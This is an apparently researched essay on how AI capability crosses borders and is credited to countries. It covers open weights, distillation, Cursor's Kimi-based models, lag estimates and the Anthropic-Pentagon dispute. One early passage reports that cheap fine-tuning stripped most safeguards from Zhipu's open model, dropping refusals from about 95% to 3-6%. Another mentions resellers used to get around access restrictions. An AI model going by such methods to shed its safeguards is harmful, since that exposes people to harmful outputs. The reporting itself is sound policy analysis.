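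If the MATCH Act passes and the allies comply, Chinese chipmakers will face much the same restrictions from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Congress will have written those restrictions, rather than the three governments deciding on them together.

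## Which country a model belongs to

Chips and researchers cross borders before a lab trains a model, and the finished model can cross them far more easily because it is a file. Its developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. A rival can train its own model on the original model's answers, a technique called distillation. The developer's researchers can also publish their methods.

### What crosses the border and what stays behind

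Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can keep running it whatever the developer later decides. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. This can be very cheap. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional report, it cost an estimated $4,400 to strip most of the safeguards from the newest open model of the Chinese lab Zhipu. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from about 95% to 3–6%. But the developer usually keeps the training data, the training code and what it learned from failed attempts, so a downloader can change the model but can't repeat the training that produced it.

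In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the best answers and trains its own model (the student) to give similar ones. The student can pick up the skills that the questions cover, but it doesn't get the teacher's weights. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, includes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A student must already be capable to learn much from so few examples.

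A published method gives other developers only an idea, which they can't use without data and chips. In 2024 DeepSeek described a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program rewards good attempts. Developers had usually trained a second model to predict how well each attempt would turn out. DeepSeek avoided this by having the model write several answers to the same question and rewarding those that scored above the group's average. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, later used a version of this method for its Olmo 3 models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that the most popular papers on its site come largely from Chinese organisations. That may be partly because the leading American labs now publish little about their main models.

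### Three ways to have a capability

An American company could download a Chinese model, fine-tune it on rented servers in Japan and sell access to a French bank. Which country has the capability then depends on whether "having" it means being able to use the model, modify it or build its successor.

| | What it takes | Who can do it in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Access to a running copy | The American company, and the French bank for as long as the company serves it |
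| Modify | The weights, suitable data and a modest number of chips | The American company |
| Build the successor | A large cluster, training data and an experienced team | The Chinese developer |

Japan's government could shut down the servers, but the company could quickly copy the model file to another country. The Chinese developer can still use and modify its original model, but it can't access the fine-tuned version or recall the weights it released.

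The answer would change if the American company gave the bank the fine-tuned weights. The bank could then run and modify the model on its own machines, and neither the company nor its government could switch it off remotely. If the Chinese developer stopped publishing, everyone would keep the models they already had, but the American company would eventually need another source of new ones. How soon would depend on what the model is used for. A model that summarises phone calls may be good enough for years, while one that looks for security holes in software falls behind as soon as attackers get a better one.

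### American products built on Chinese weights

Something close to this example happened with Cursor, a coding tool made by the San Francisco company Anysphere. In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2 as its own model. An outside developer found that it was a modified version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger as admitting, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

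Cursor had done much of the work itself. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, came from the Kimi base. The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights, but handyai's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own later training used 85% of the total compute.

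Composer 2.5 is mostly American by share of compute, but that is a poor measure of dependence, because Cursor's training built on skills that the Kimi model already had. A better measure is what Cursor needed to replace Kimi. In April it began a partnership with SpaceX, which gave it access to one of the world's largest collections of AI chips. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reports that the two companies were training a new model from scratch on more than 100,000 chips. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that by November Cursor had told Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor could modify a Chinese model as a start-up, but it turned to SpaceX's chips to train a replacement.

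Most American users of Chinese models have no such plans. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

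The committees' chairmen compare this to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread through rural American networks because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison makes sense for tracing, because developers can modify a model, rename it and build it into other products until nobody remembers where it came from. It works less well for removal. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

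American companies also have alternatives to Chinese models. The committees found that the best American open model ranked only tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. But the strongest American models are closed, and anyone in the United States can rent them at a higher price. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output, about 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $15 from Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If DoorDash lost access to new Chinese models, higher bills would be a bigger problem than lost capability. By the test from the Manhattan Project, this is a weak dependence, because nobody can withdraw the models already downloaded and replacements exist.

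### Counting models by country

A few years ago, Chinese developers built on American weights, mostly those of Meta's Llama models. In 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture, the layout of its computations, for its Yi-34B model but trained the weights itself. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutes linked to China's military had fine-tuned Llama to build an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes how such researchers also trained Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models.

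Since then, Chinese models have become the more common starting point. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese ones had passed American ones in total downloads by August 2025. By March 2026 they led by more than 400 million downloads. The table uses newer figures from an August 2026 report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The download figures are taken from CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), and the counts of derived models from Constellation Research, both of which cite the Hugging Face report.

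| Developer | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026 | Derived models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | about 58,000 |

Alibaba reports higher totals, at more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derived models, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The download total includes other websites, such as China's ModelScope.

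Qwen has almost five times Google's downloads but less than twice its derived models, so the size of its lead depends on what one counts. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems may fetch the same model thousands of times, while Airbnb can answer all its customers from one download. They are also hard to divide by country. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%, but noted that about half of all downloads on the site are of models by individuals or groups without a clear home country.

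Researchers need a rule for assigning derived models to countries. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives each one the nationality of the model family it started from, when the lineage is clear. Composer 2 would then be Chinese. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a version of Llama on answers from its own R1 model. That version would be American, even though it learned its reasoning from a Chinese model and a Chinese company published it. The rule is sensible for tracking how far Qwen or Llama has spread, but it is a bad way to find out who can modify a model or build the next one.

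### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that they used resellers known as transfer stations to get around regional restrictions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

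Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning instead called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

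Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

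The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence that the companies wanted answers from American models, but they don't show how much the answers improved the companies' own models. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

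Even 100 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek says it used to train V3. Those answers can matter more than their volume suggests, because a few thousand well-chosen examples can noticeably change how a model reasons. But a lab still needs chips for the much larger first stage of training. Moonshot reportedly fears losing its overseas computing, which suggests that chips are a serious constraint however much it learns from Claude.

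DeepSeek's work also shows how hard it is to separate the sources of progress. Its experimental model R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning without a teacher's worked examples. Yet when Nature published the R1 research in 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A lab can learn from a rival's model through such pages without querying it.

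This evidence better supports calling American models' answers one factor in the companies' progress than the main reason for it, though they could be a large factor in skills such as coding, which the companies are said to have targeted. A proper test would compare the same company's progress with and without those answers. Washington blocked overseas access to Fable 5 for a few weeks in summer 2026, but that was too short a period for such a comparison.

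### How separate the two efforts are

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to reject the premise that American and Chinese AI development are separate when he says, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If he is right, Chinese labs advance when American labs release something better, so an American lab that speeds up to stay ahead of China also speeds China up. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the United States must hurry because China would otherwise get ahead.

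But Bessent's "never" is too strong. A model trained only to imitate another will rarely surpass it, but a lab can use imitation to catch up cheaply and then continue with its own reinforcement learning. If American progress stopped, Chinese labs would probably slow down but not stop.

American labs depend less on Chinese labs than Chinese labs depend on them. If Chinese labs stopped work, the leading American labs would lose some useful papers and a source of price competition. Companies such as Airbnb would lose more, because they would have to pay more for newer models. Some American suppliers would also lose customers. The House committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs.

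Defenders of the national description can reply that the best models seldom cross borders as files. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their strongest models, and they don't release some models at all. Alibaba, whose open models are the most downloaded, has started to do the same with Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November 2026 without publishing the weights, according to Bloomberg. Alibaba says the model rivals the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, and people who use open models depend on someone else to publish the next version.

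This reply is good on the question of building successors, because publishing a model doesn't give away the ability to train a better one, which remains concentrated in a few companies in two countries. It is weaker on use and modification, which spread to anyone with the file. Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent distillation. Nearly all the models that the agencies say Chinese companies distilled were closed. A company can keep outsiders from collecting a model's answers by not releasing it at all, but then it gives up sales that would help pay for the next one.

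American companies that use Chinese models depend on Chinese labs for future versions, but one lab's decision to stop publishing matters little while others continue. Airbnb, for example, could replace Qwen with a model from Moonshot or DeepSeek. The Chinese labs would probably all stop together only if their government told them to, and the House committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If the labs did all stop, American companies could keep using the Chinese models they already had, but they would need an American lab, or a better American open model, for anything newer.

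## How capabilities are credited to countries

Cursor's Composer 2 is hard to credit to one country because a San Francisco company built it from a Beijing lab's weights. Most published counts of AI models by country draw on the same Epoch AI database, but researchers apply different rules to it.

### Three rules for one database

Epoch AI's documentation describes 3,731 models. For each one, it records the country or countries of the organisations that developed the model, and labels an organisation "Multinational" if it is associated with several countries. A separate field records the older model, if any, that the developer started from. Composer 2 would therefore be listed as American, and its Chinese origin would appear only in the field for the older model.

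Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's data for its yearly AI Index but credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there, so a joint project can count for two countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the authors' primary organisation.

These rules produce different results for NVILA 8B, a model that Nvidia developed with four American universities and Tsinghua University. Epoch AI lists it under both China and the United States. Under the AI Index's rule, one author from Tsinghua would be enough to add a model to China's count. If Nvidia is the primary organisation, Our World in Data's rule would count the model only as American.

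The author rule has a practical problem too. Epoch AI has authors' names for only 73% of its models but a country for 98%, so for many models the country presumably comes from the company rather than a paper.

Google DeepMind is the hardest major lab to assign to a country, because its head office is in London and its owner is in California. Epoch AI lists the lab's Gemini models as both American and British in a dataset comparing Chinese and American models, but as American only in the data behind a May 2026 comparison of open and closed models. The AI Index also seems to count DeepMind's models as American only. It lists them under Google, which released 12 notable models in 2025, but credits Britain with only one model that year.

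### The counts

A model counts as notable if it has many citations, a high training cost, significant use, state-of-the-art results or historical importance. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain had one each, so Europe had two.

The previous edition counted 40 American, 15 Chinese and three European models for 2024. The Next Web (2026) compared the two editions and reported that China's count had doubled. But Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region in 2025, which would require revised 2024 figures above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. Revisions alone therefore more than doubled China's 2024 count, and the 2025 count will probably rise too.

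Comparing the first published figures from each edition can mislead, even if every edition takes its snapshot equally early, because a more thorough search by Epoch AI would raise the count just as an increase in models would. Fudan University makes this comparison when it cites a fall in the American count from 61 in 2023 to 40 in 2024, with China at 15 in both years, as a sign of a narrowing gap.

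A country's share also depends on how good a model has to be to count. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduces an AI Index chart of all models, notable or not. It shows 1,618 from the United States, 849 from China and 666 from Europe and Central Asia. Europe looks like a serious competitor on that chart, but it accounts for very few of the notable models of 2025.

Epoch AI also has a stricter label, "frontier model", for models that were in the top five by training compute when they were released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would not qualify, because at least five earlier models used more compute. Yet it scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with roughly 11 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. A count of these frontier models mostly shows which countries' companies can afford the largest training runs.

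A few companies account for much of each national total. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. South Korea came third mainly because of LG, which released four models. If Google's 12 models counted as British, the American total would fall from 50 to 38 and Britain would replace South Korea in third place.

### How a lead in months is calculated

Counting models gives a barely notable model the same weight as the world's best one. To compare countries' best models, analysts usually express the gap as time. They take the follower's best score today, find the day the leader first had a model that scored at least as high, and count the days since.

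*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trailed the best public closed models on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

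A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind, although its score had not changed.

Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and this affects the result in at least two ways. First, Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A comparison of countries should use that date, which makes the lag at launch 52 days. Second, Raschka's open-weight category leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which could be stronger than the open ones.

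News reports often turn these figures into gaps between countries. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says the model reached that level "within 93 days", which changes the comparison and counts the month after publication as catch-up time. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Tom's Hardware presented this as a gap between Chinese and American models in its headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

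Treating the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States is less misleading than it once was, because the best open models are now mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. In 2024 it would have been plainly wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out, is an American model, so its lag was not a measure of China's.

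Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been on average seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also estimates that open models were on average three months behind closed ones between January 2023 and October 2025. One likely reason for the difference is that Meta's open models stayed close to closed ones while Chinese labs were still catching up.

### Why the estimates differ

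How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, published by Epoch AI in October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had the cyber capabilities closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This estimate, too, compares one open model with the closed frontier. In its own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found two Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

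Even for general ability, the choice of index can triple the estimated gap between countries. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 just after its July launch. It was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, in which Kimi K3 is strong. Epoch AI instead estimates how hard each test is and how capable a model must be to get the scores it did, so doing well on many similar tests helps less.

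Public tests probably overstate the abilities of models that trail the frontier, because a lab can train for questions it can see. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on statistical choices. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) explain that Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which gives the open model the benefit of the doubt. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average gap for early 2026 would be six months instead of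 four.

All of these figures describe the past. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That date now looks too late, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has already passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 rated Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview. However, the two analysts used different indexes.

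### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B have three AI companies each. On the same test, the best models from A's companies score 100, 97 and 80, and those from B's score 95, 94 and 93. Now suppose the company with the 97-scoring model has its head office in a third country, C, and someone decides to credit it there.

| | A | B | A without its second company | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100, 97, 80 | 95, 94, 93 | 100, 80 | 97 |
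| Best model | 100 | 95 | 100 | 97 |
| Average | 92.3 | 94 | 90 | 97 |
| Companies at 90 or above | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A has the best model, but B has the highest average. Crediting the second company to C changes none of the models or A's best score, but it lowers A's average from 92.3 to 90. C, with that one company, then has the highest average and a better top model than B.

Another weakness of the average is that it can rise when a country loses a company. If A's weakest company closed, A's average would rise from 92.3 to 98.5. Counting the companies above some level avoids this problem, but the result depends on the level chosen.

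Google DeepMind is a similar case. In the May 2026 data that Edwards and Emberson used, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. If Google DeepMind had been counted as British, the United States would still have ranked first, but Britain would have ranked ahead of China. The estimates' error margins overlap, so this order is uncertain.

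### Which measure suits which question

*First arrival.* If the question is who will first build a model with some dangerous or valuable ability, only the best model matters, and A is ahead. B's average is irrelevant because having three good companies doesn't give it a model that scores 100. Public scores are a late sign of who got there first. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the scores earlier with private models.

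*Military use.* A country's armed forces can use only the models they have access to. If A's best company refused to work with them and the government could not compel it, they would have to use the model that scores 97. If the company behind that model answered to C's government and also refused, they would have to use the model that scores 80. For military purposes, a country's second and third companies therefore matter as backups, and who effectively controls a company matters more than the nationality a database lists for it.

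In a war, scaling01 argues, the number and speed of a country's chips would determine how many copies of a model it could run and how fast. By that standard, the American advantage is much larger than a lead of a few months suggests, since the United States has about seven times China's compute.

Some tasks, though, don't require the most capable model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download this model, including the armed forces of countries with no AI company. Closed models could do as much half a year earlier, but that lead does little to help someone whose browser is still unpatched.

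For AI to spread through the economy, businesses need models that are good enough, affordable and available in quantity. Country B's average of 94 is a reasonable guide to what its businesses can use if they buy from a mix of domestic suppliers, but a poor one if they can buy from A. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price. Many companies would do well to accept the lower score for the lower price.

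A good model also spreads slowly if its developer has too few chips to serve it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, many of them outside China. Some of the economic benefit of a Chinese model therefore goes to other countries, and counts of models by developer's nationality miss it. Measuring this spread would require counting use by country.

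### What survives every rule

The United States ranks first under every rule considered here, both in the number of notable models and in having the best public model. Crediting Google DeepMind to Britain doesn't change that, because OpenAI and Anthropic are enough to keep the United States ahead. The concentration of leading companies in the United States and China is almost as robust. The one serious exception is Google DeepMind in London, which counts as American if companies are credited by ownership or voting control. Crediting by ownership would move ByteDance out of China but leave DeepSeek there.

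The size of the American lead is much less certain. The United States had 20 more notable models than China in 2025, or eight more if Google's models are counted as British. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Estimates of the gap range from under two months to about ten, depending on the tests, the dates and whether the analyst compared countries at all. Third place can go to South Korea or Britain, and second place, when countries are ranked by their best model, can go to China or Britain.

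National trends can also hide large differences between companies. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's index were rising by 25 points a year, Zhipu's by 16, and OpenAI's and Moonshot's by about 14. The figure for Anthropic falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score is itself an estimate. By these estimates, the United States was pulling away from China because of Anthropic, while OpenAI was improving slightly more slowly than Zhipu. Someone who wants to know whether the American lead will last would learn more from Anthropic's plans than from a national average.

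## Whether governments direct their AI companies

If a government can change its AI companies' plans, the country is a good unit for predicting what those companies do. Theories of rivalry between states often assume this control by treating each state as a unitary actor, meaning that it has one set of goals and carries out its choices like a single decision-maker.

The main obstacle to governments directing their AI companies is what economists call the principal-agent problem. A government (the principal) relies on a company (the agent) that has its own aims and knows more about the work. The government can inspect the work, pay for results or hire another company. Inspection is hard in frontier AI because the leading labs understand the technology better than the officials who regulate them (Segal, *The AI Balance of Power*).

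Government control comes in degrees:

- *Command*: the government decides what the company builds or supplies, and the company has to comply.
- *Veto*: the government can forbid a release, an export or a sale, but it cannot make the company do something new.
- *Bargaining*: each side has something the other wants, and the company can refuse at a price.
- *Influence*: the government persuades or subsidises, and the company can ignore it at little cost.

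A government may be able to veto one of a company's decisions but only influence another. Open disagreements are better evidence of which power it has than cases where the two sides agree, because a company that does what its government wants may simply want the same thing.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The best-documented disagreement began with a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, which the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual,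 as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but dropped most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

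On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

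Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

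Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic was a much bigger threat to the company than losing the Pentagon's own contract. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the measures could cost the company several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

One law, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, and that it could not alter or switch off a model once the model was running on military systems. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors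 from dealing with Anthropic, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Pentagon did better under the other law, from 2018. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it upheld it two to one. The majority opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), read the 2018 law as covering the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, which the Pentagon would need. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

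The two courts could reach opposite results because they applied different definitions of a supply-chain risk, but they disagree more directly about the government's motive. Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the Washington majority found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings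 that had favoured the executive.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The Pentagon's argument is serious, because an officer planning an operation needs to know whether the tools will work. This uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to order a military contractor to stop using Claude in its unrelated civilian business.

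### What the Pentagon got

The Pentagon finished removing Claude about two months after its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it, according to the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Palantir sells the system that had to be changed, so his account may be too favourable.

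The Pentagon never got Claude without the two restrictions. It tried to bargain, failed, and turned to other suppliers, as any customer can. It could do this because Google, OpenAI and xAI were willing to supply it. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of Trump's order. If all four companies had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel a company to drop them. Much of its strength against Anthropic came from competition between the labs. Some employees of the rival labs saw a shared interest, and a group from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

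The American government did not behave as a unitary actor either. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April while the rest of the department was under orders to remove the company's products. Meanwhile, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos.

### Claude in the Iran war

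The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Claude, which was being phased out, was still sorting and analysing information in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by Palantir. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

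Amodei's answer fits the court record, since Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts. This reverses the usual principal-agent problem, because the military knew far more than Anthropic about what Claude was doing, even though Anthropic knew more about how Claude worked. Once a model runs on classified systems, the government effectively controls it, and the supplier has only a contract whose terms it cannot check are being followed. Anthropic's leverage came from the next version of the model, much as Britain's leverage after 1945 came from uranium ore it had not yet delivered.

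### Who pays and who knows

Frontier AI is mostly privately funded, whereas the US government paid for the Manhattan Project and owned what it produced. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different years and much of the private money went to companies that don't train frontier models. It also leaves out federal defence spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was $1.8 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Even with that added, private investment is about 20 times as large, though classified programmes could narrow the gap.

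The funding imbalance already existed in 2021, when the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone (Chesterman 2025, *Silicon Sovereigns*). A government that pays for so little of the work has few chances to steer it through funding.

The US government may not know what models its AI companies have, and it can't direct the use of a model it doesn't know about. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before offering it to anyone outside the company, but the briefing seems to have been voluntary. Bills now before Congress would make officials' access to such information less dependent on a company's goodwill.

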